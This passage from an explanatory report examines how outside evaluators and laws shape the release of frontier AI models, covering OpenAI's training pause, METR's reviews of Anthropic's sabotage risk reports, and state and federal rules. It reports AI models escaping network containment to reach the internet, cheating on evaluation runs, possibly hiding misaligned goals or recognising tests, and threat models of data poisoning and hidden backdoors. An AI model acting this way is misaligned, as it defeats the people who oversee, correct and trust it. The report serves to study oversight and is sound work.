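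OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names this incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the company's decision to slow down. It does not credit an outside evaluator with either, but it gives no source for the evidence about Astra, so outside testers may have contributed to it. The slowdown was a much larger burden than a one-day repair. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, and it estimated that expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

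On September 20, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation for the pause that followed: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, and the incident showed that OpenAI's relied on a false assumption.

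This is probably the clearest example in any of these cases of a finding affecting a decision. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and then all similar work on its most capable models, only because the network restrictions had failed. According to 日本時事新聞, that work resumed after October 1, once OpenAI had found the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a new run with additional alignment work.

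Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had described a new OpenAI procedure in August that required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a quick, accurate alert can take hours to stop a run even when it reaches staff who are able and required to act, an outside evaluator's advice can easily go unheeded when no rule requires the company to act on it.

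OpenAI's own warnings had several advantages over an outside test report. They concerned real events, so nobody could dismiss them as artefacts of a simulation. They came during training, before OpenAI had promised customers a product. The September warning also contradicted a specific written assumption, whereas an outside evaluator usually reports that a model did something worrying in a test, and the developer then has to decide what that implies.

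The comparison is somewhat unfair to outside testing because OpenAI paused training and internal work, not a scheduled launch. These cases don't show whether OpenAI would have responded the same way to an equally alarming outside report, but they are some evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a costly delay for safety.

### Reviews before wider use

After the September incident, OpenAI began to formalise these decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

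OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may halt training or decline to release a model if the evidence is insufficient. Before staff use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the warnings its monitors raised while staff used the model. Outside evaluators also test OpenAI's most capable models.

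Safety cases could give outside findings more weight. An evaluator who can see the developer's assumptions can choose tests that could disprove them, and a failed assumption is harder to dismiss than a high score on an unfamiliar test. This depends on OpenAI sharing the safety case with evaluators and on someone outside the team that wrote it judging whether it still holds.

Outside testing comes in the last stage, before public release. This is a weakness because OpenAI's staff may already have used the model by then, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. METR had this concern about GPT-5, and Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 also covered internal use. An outside finding may still change what the public gets, but it comes too late to affect the decision to let staff use the model.

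OpenAI has also used its own models for work that an outside evaluator might do. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company's strongest models attacked the new barriers and found further ways to escape isolation and reach the internet. Such tests can run continuously and with access that no outsider has. But OpenAI builds, tests and repairs the barriers itself and decides when they are good enough, so a mistaken belief shared across the company could go unnoticed at every step.

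### Findings that leave no public trace

A defender of current practice can reply that outside testing works mostly in private. An evaluator reports a fault, the developer repairs it, and the released model looks like one that never had it. The public learned about UK AISI's reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 only in September 2025, after both launches. If OpenAI had not written about the work, outsiders might have concluded that UK AISI had no influence on either product.

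Delays are just as hard for outsiders to detect, because developers seldom commit publicly to a launch date far ahead. System cards don't help much either. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, gives results for the final model unless it states otherwise, so readers learn about faults in earlier snapshots only where Anthropic chose to discuss them. The evaluator may know more but be under a non-disclosure agreement.

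Outside testing may change a release even if it finds nothing. A developer that expects Apollo to look for deception has a reason to look for it first and fix what it finds. Anthropic's testers might have searched less thoroughly for sabotage if they had not expected an outside evaluator to look for it too. In that case, Apollo had more influence than its redundant findings suggest. No system card could show this, because it depends on what the staff would have done without the prospect of an outside test.

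All of this is plausible, and some of it is surely true, but the reply gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind because it can account for any evidence. Its defenders can cite visible repairs as proof of influence, and take the absence of visible repairs as a sign that the influence was private.

The public record is also a biased sample. Developers have much more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed in one business day than one they decided not to fix, so the published cases probably overstate the share of findings that developers act on. They probably also understate the number of repairs that outsiders have prompted, because many repairs stay private.

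A second test by the same evaluator shows whether a fault is still there, whatever the developer says about its motives. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards again after the repairs and found them harder to defeat. For Claude Opus 4, only Anthropic has compared the version Apollo warned about with the version customers received.

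## Results published after release and who controls them

METR did later examine Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was safe, but it published that review 159 days after the launch. Other outside findings have reached the public anywhere from launch day to several months later:

| Model | Outside work | Launch | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's evaluation | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | none |
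| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's evaluation | June 26, 2026 (limited) | June 26, 2026 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's review of the sabotage risk report | February 5, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 35 days |
| ChatGPT Agent | Security and safeguard tests by CAISI and UK AISI | July 2025 | September 2025 | about two months |
| gpt-oss | METR's review of OpenAI's method | August 5, 2025 | October 23, 2025 | 79 days |
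| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's review of a section on automated research | February 5, 2026 | May 2026 | 85 to 115 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | METR's review of the sabotage risk report | May 22, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 159 days |

These lags show how long the public waited for results that the developer often learns much earlier. For example, OpenAI had already changed its tests of gpt-oss in response to outside criticism when METR published a summary of its part in that work. By contrast, METR formally began each of its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports after the model was already on sale.

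If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still respond to a finding after release by repairing the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss, because anyone may have kept a copy.

A successful repair prevents only the harm that would have come after it. Suppose customers use a model for 180 days before its successor replaces it, and a flaw does the same amount of harm every day. A repair on day 35 prevents 81% of the harm, and a repair on day 159 prevents 12%. If the successor arrives after 90 days, the day 35 repair prevents 61%, and the day 159 repair comes too late to prevent any.

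### October 2025: a wrong answer about training

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in harmful ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding backdoors in code.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually extensive access to the evidence. A small METR team received an unredacted draft on August 20, 90 days after Claude Opus 4 launched. It also saw a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below a higher autonomy threshold. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about the early checkpoint that Apollo had advised against deploying.

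Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions, similar to the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. It first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

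METR said its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic had apparently given a wrong answer in good faith, and the mistake was discovered only because METR kept asking.

METR still disagreed with parts of the final version. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but thought the model might recognise a test or favour a misaligned goal almost by instinct, without showing it in its written reasoning. METR therefore considered Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research, since that difficulty depends on the company's precautions.

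An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low, and both models stayed available.

To check Anthropic's answers on the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview would probably not have exposed false answers. METR warned that it had taken many claims on trust, and that its process would not withstand a developer trying to game it.

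### March 2026: reassurance from the launch itself

Anthropic (2026) published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, five days after launching the model. METR received the unredacted version the next day and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR published its review on March 12. METR had seen another internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

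In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR made two main objections. The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 cheating runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests.

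The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse on them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

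METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic's revisions. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training could also produce them. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends the first, which covers Anthropic's original argument (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see what Anthropic got wrong and then corrected, whereas in 2025 they learned only how many issues the earlier draft had listed.

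METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed available. But METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It would have had less reason to accept the same argument before the release, when that evidence did not exist.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's models as a whole. One section assesses the risk that automated research could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or let AI systems cause catastrophes of their own. Anthropic rated this risk very low because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such research.

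METR began reviewing the section on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. METR saw a private supplement with the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, and some results from internal monitoring for faster AI progress. In May, METR (2026) reported that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had relied mainly on the same 16-person survey, because most of its other autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. The key question was whether modest improvements to the surrounding software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have shown that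 nobody expected this even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five, however, had never directly answered the question. METR had also written in March that all five had changed their answers, so in its third review it corrected both its second review and Anthropic's report.

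METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which considered whether AI could fully automate research but not whether progress could accelerate dramatically before then. If AI ran every experiment and analysed the results, the pace might be dangerous even if people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. It would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had been inadequate, rated some issues "critical". It did not use that grade in any of the three reviews.

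The same review might therefore have influenced the release decision if it had come before the launch, since Anthropic would have had to find better evidence or release the model over METR's objection. In May it led only to corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed available, and the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

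### Who can stop publication

METR worked on all three reviews under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic read each one before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the first review. For the two reviews in 2026, it also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

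Throughout the 2026 reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. This made a veto on publication less useful, because journalists and customers could have asked what happened to a review that never appeared, though they still wouldn't have known what was in it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw from the assessment without public disclosure. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw. Nothing suggests that any company did, but the public would not have been told.

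An evaluator's staff can't easily get around a veto by speaking informally. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and tells staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. Staff may compare METR's published results for two models, but outside official communications they should not say that no developer has a model close to doing some task, even if they believe it and it would reassure people. The policy also warns them against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. These are sensible precautions for an organisation that several competing companies trust with their secrets. They also mean that a developer that controls METR's official reports controls nearly everything the public can learn from METR about an unreleased model.

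### Redacting a secret and hiding a bad result

A developer may have a good reason to remove a passage, such as keeping a training method from competitors or a weakness from attackers. It may also want to hide an embarrassing result. Only someone who has seen both versions can tell which, so METR judges Anthropic's redactions as well as its arguments. It asks how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether they outweigh the public's interest, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements with the report.

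In 2025 the redactions covered details of training, data filtering, internal research and the differences between models. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep these details secret, but METR's conclusions depended partly on one of them, an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up training for Claude Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public version that it had shared such an estimate, so readers know that the number matters and that an outsider has seen it.

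METR found all five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report reasonable, with small reservations. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, and that "public safety" was an incomplete label for another redaction because it also protected the company's security.

Secrecy can still weaken criticism when nobody intends it to. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor that its goals were unlikely to be very different. METR replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for that argument to hold. During Anthropic's review before publication, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about those changes. The size of the changes was both a trade secret and evidence against Anthropic's argument, so the public got the objection without the facts needed to judge its strength. METR said that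 none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

METR states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful but depends heavily on METR's judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal. It also had a fairly high threshold for objecting to redactions.

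The statement doesn't cover what METR itself chose to leave out. METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. That is ordinary care, though METR acknowledges that its wish for good relations with the companies influenced such judgements. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Those comparisons might have been the most useful part for a customer choosing a supplier or a legislator who wants to know which company is falling behind.

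Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review of a redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The decision on whether the redactions are that serious rests with Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

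According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, from which Anthropic had redacted an incident. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), urged the Trust to request one next time. Without a review, the public has no independent opinion on whether Anthropic removed the incident to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

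### Payment and future access

Evaluators who depend on developers may soften their reports without anyone asking them to. METR avoids the most obvious cause by relying on donations, and it promises to disclose in the relevant report any conflict of interest it can't resolve. But in the forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that METR is not immune to conflicting incentives. Some of its free access to models continues even when it isn't evaluating anything for the developer.

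Under OpenAI's terms, an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on the result, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. An unpaid evaluator also wants access to the next model, so refusing money removes only part of the problem. METR says it offered companies a silent exit partly because it needed good relationships with them.

A reader who commented on METR's summary thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true while testing is voluntary. METR's May review shows that an evaluator in this position can still publish sharp criticism, but METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. METR's independence and the company's restraint would face a harder test if METR told a company that its model was too dangerous to use and wanted to publish that conclusion.

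Anthropic's policy for formal external reviews would reduce some of this pressure. It excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and advises against choosing teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Under this policy, Anthropic would not have the general veto it held over METR's reviews in 2026.

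### Arguments for and against late reviews

A late review gives evaluators more time. METR spent 69 days on its first review of Anthropic, and its most valuable finding, about pressure on the model's reasoning, came from a follow-up question. It would have been hard to reach that finding in the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

Late findings can also improve later models. Anthropic proposed ways to reduce training pressure on the reasoning of future models, and the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 explained how it had dealt with this pressure in several models. Customers benefit too, because a business that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour needs to know that training may have made this check less reliable.

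The main objection to late reviews is that they make it normal to release first. A developer can get credit for outside scrutiny without risking a delay. The burden of proof may also shift from the developer, who has to show before release that the model is safe, to critics, who have to explain a few weeks later why nothing has gone wrong. A similar shift happened on the night before the Challenger launch.

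A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about rare disasters. If major incidents happened at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 12 days. The absence of smaller incidents is more informative if they are common and someone would notice them. But a model that misbehaves only when it has a good opportunity could look safe for months.

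This objection applies to using late reviews to justify a release, not to doing the reviews at all. If METR had declined to review Claude Opus 4 because the model was already public, the launch date would have been the same, but Anthropic would have published a less accurate report and might not have discovered its mistake about training.

A late review is most useful if it ends before the developer makes its next similar decision. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and asks formal reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving one. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can currently approve the report before those comments arrive. The company says it will try to have external reviews finished before its board and Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this. If reviews finished by then, a reviewer could point out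 that a survey of 16 people can't support a conclusion, and Anthropic would still have time to gather better evidence.

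## What laws, codes and standards require

Anthropic could drop its plan to finish outside reviews before its board considers a risk report, because the plan is only company policy. Laws and signed codes are harder to abandon, but their effect depends on what they require. A rule can require outside testing, enough time and access for evaluators, disclosure of the results by the developer, or a response to them. It can also let a bad result delay or stop the release. A rule that covers only testing and disclosure may produce only documentation.

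The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI details duties under the AI Act, a binding law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The White House Accord, the government institutes' agreements with developers, and AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators, are all voluntary. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is pending in Congress, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill.

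| Instrument | Outside testing | Time and access | Disclosure | Response | Stopping or delaying a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Yes, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" access, with 20 business days as a guide | Report to the EU regulator by launch | Developer must weigh the evidence | Developer may not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |
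| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | Public report by launch | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Public report by launch | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | No minimum window | Public report by launch | No | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Outside audit of controls | No | Reports to a board committee | Board committee ensures repairs | No |
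| US and UK institutes' agreements (voluntary) | Yes, by agreement | No public minimum | No general duty | No | No |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | No | "Sufficient" technical access | Terms on transparency | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Access on request, no minimum window | Redacted reports within 30 days | Written reply within 14 days | Commerce Department can order it if a catastrophe is imminent |
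| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Yes | None reported | None reported | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | A court can order it if a catastrophe is imminent |

### Europe's 20 business days

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The Code, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

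Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the developer makes the initial judgement that an update is minor.

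Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and test methods, so the figure is a benchmark and not a strict minimum. Few evaluators have had that long. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or 15 business days. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before launch, or about 16 business days. Neither case is necessarily a breach, and GPT-5 came out only five days after the Act's duties for these models began.

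The Code is vaguer about access, which must be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these standards to their own levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. A developer could argue for a less demanding interpretation than theirs.

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if the signatory itself finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, normally gets the signatory's report by the time of launch, so it has little chance to object beforehand.

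The Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, so these powers are new. They are better suited to withdrawing a model than to delaying its release, because the Commission will usually learn the details of a model after it goes on sale.

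### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar, apart from the audits in Illinois.

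These laws turn a company's published promises into legal duties. If a company's framework promised every evaluator four weeks of access, the company would have to provide it. Existing promises are much looser. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". With wording like OpenAI's, a company in a hurry could argue that outside testing was not feasible.

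In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act follows California's template, which has no such ban.

Illinois went further than the other two on verification. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its annual independent audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI endorsed the law, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

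### Auditing a company and testing a model

An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company met its obligations under the law, including whether it followed its own framework, while an evaluator who tests a model before release tries to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. A company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if its framework doesn't cover the danger. When Apollo advised against deploying the early Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's policy did not cover deception, so an auditor could have found full compliance with the policy even if Anthropic had not responded to Apollo's warning.

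An annual audit also comes late. If a company breaks its framework on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average. A company that launches a model every two months will have launched about three more by then.

But an audit can reveal things that no test of a model would, such as a skipped test, a threshold quietly raised before launch, or a false answer to an evaluator's questions. When METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees, it had to rely on volunteers. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a right of access to the staff and records they need. Such audits would make pre-release tests more trustworthy but couldn't replace them.

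### Voluntary commitments

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company runs controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

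The board committee is an improvement in principle, because most voluntary schemes do not require anyone to act on findings. However, the outside evaluator assesses the company's controls and does not have to test a particular model before release. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Government testing before release is also voluntary. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" under its agreements (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). The UK institute has no statutory power to demand a model, and the UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is not legally binding. Such agreements have given evaluators regular access but little time, as with the short windows for Claude Opus 4.6.

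An executive order of June 2 set up another voluntary scheme for federal reviews. According to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for coverage is classified. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could submit a model two days before launch and still fit the scheme. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't tell which models the scheme covers.

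AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever they are measuring. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. It can't oblige a developer to accept testing, but an evaluator can cite it when turning down poor terms, and a law could later refer to it.

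### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

The bill separates the compliance audit from the judgement about safety. Large developers would need an annual audit similar to Illinois's. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only its staff use.

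At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not keep a bad finding from the government. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing what it will do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is adequate. The procedure does not delay a launch in the meantime. The bill sets no minimum window before release, so a company could launch a model its verifier had never tested, unless the department's regulations prevented it.

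A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The Secretary would have to publish it, with any necessary redactions. By contrast, the government never published the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

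Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures and also requires the risk to be imminent.

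The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to first convince a federal court that the model is dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

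Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but not if it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

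Anthropic's draft has some merits. Hashim, who is very critical of it, credits its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. A court hearing would also protect companies from arbitrary orders, which is a reasonable concern for Anthropic after the unexplained order in June. The company has said it will revise the wording on state laws, but that alone would not change how the government blocks a model.

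Both proposals would override state laws on outside audits, so Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Senators have discussed a third approach that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

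### Should the law set a minimum window?

Competition is the best argument for a legal minimum on evaluators' access time. A developer that gives evaluators four weeks while its rivals give three days loses weeks of sales. If every developer has to wait, this disadvantage mostly disappears.

The extra time would also make tests more sensitive. At the 2,400 runs a day assumed earlier, extending access from three days to 20 business days (28 calendar days) raises the chance of seeing a misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs from 7% to 49%. A fixed window might also keep down the cost of a delay, since a company that knows it must wait has less reason to promise customers an early date. But the company could still schedule the launch for the day after the window closes, so the rule would also need to leave time to fix any problems the tests find.

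The main objection is that no single length of time fits every release. Four weeks is too long for a minor update but may be too short for a model that recognises existing tests, because evaluators then have to build new ones. A legal minimum would also achieve little if developers met it with four weeks of ordinary customer access. Charnock and colleagues' approach, which gives evaluators more access and time for larger jumps in capability, avoids some of these problems but still leaves open who classifies each release.

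Delay would also make the public wait longer for useful models, including ones that help defenders find security flaws. A window before public release would not restrict use inside the company, where staff could work with the model for the whole four weeks.

### Should anyone be able to hold a release?

A power to hold a release would help most when the developer bears only part of the harm. In the earlier example, a developer that would bear only a quarter of the losses released a model with a 50% chance of a serious flaw. An official who counted everyone's losses would have held it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar case when the White House was considering government tests, saying in a statement that big technology companies "cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

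However, officials have their own incentives. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but few people will notice the benefits lost when they hold back a model for no good reason. They may also use their power to hold back models to punish a company they dislike. Published reasons, time limits and a quick hearing reduce these dangers, and the FRONTIER Act includes all three.

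The usefulness of a power to hold a model also depends on the quality of the tests. In the late case, an alarm from the short test was too weak to justify holding the model, even after counting the public's losses, so an official who held every flagged model would have done more harm than good. The power therefore works much better with a longer window or a second test.

Both federal proposals reserve mandatory halts for imminent catastrophes, and a pre-release test will rarely show that one is imminent. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 would not have qualified, because Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm. A milder rule could require a short pause whenever a qualified evaluator advises against release, so that the evaluator can test the final version. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, since it would let the Commerce Department order a further assessment to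 check a finding, but the company could launch the model during that assessment.

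## Evaluators placed inside the developer

Most outside evaluators test a model shortly before it goes on sale. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks, perhaps even to help build its successor. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to some of its internal systems, staff and records. They can study how the company trains, uses and monitors its models, as well as what a finished model does. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to longer ones.

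### What a test of the final checkpoint can miss

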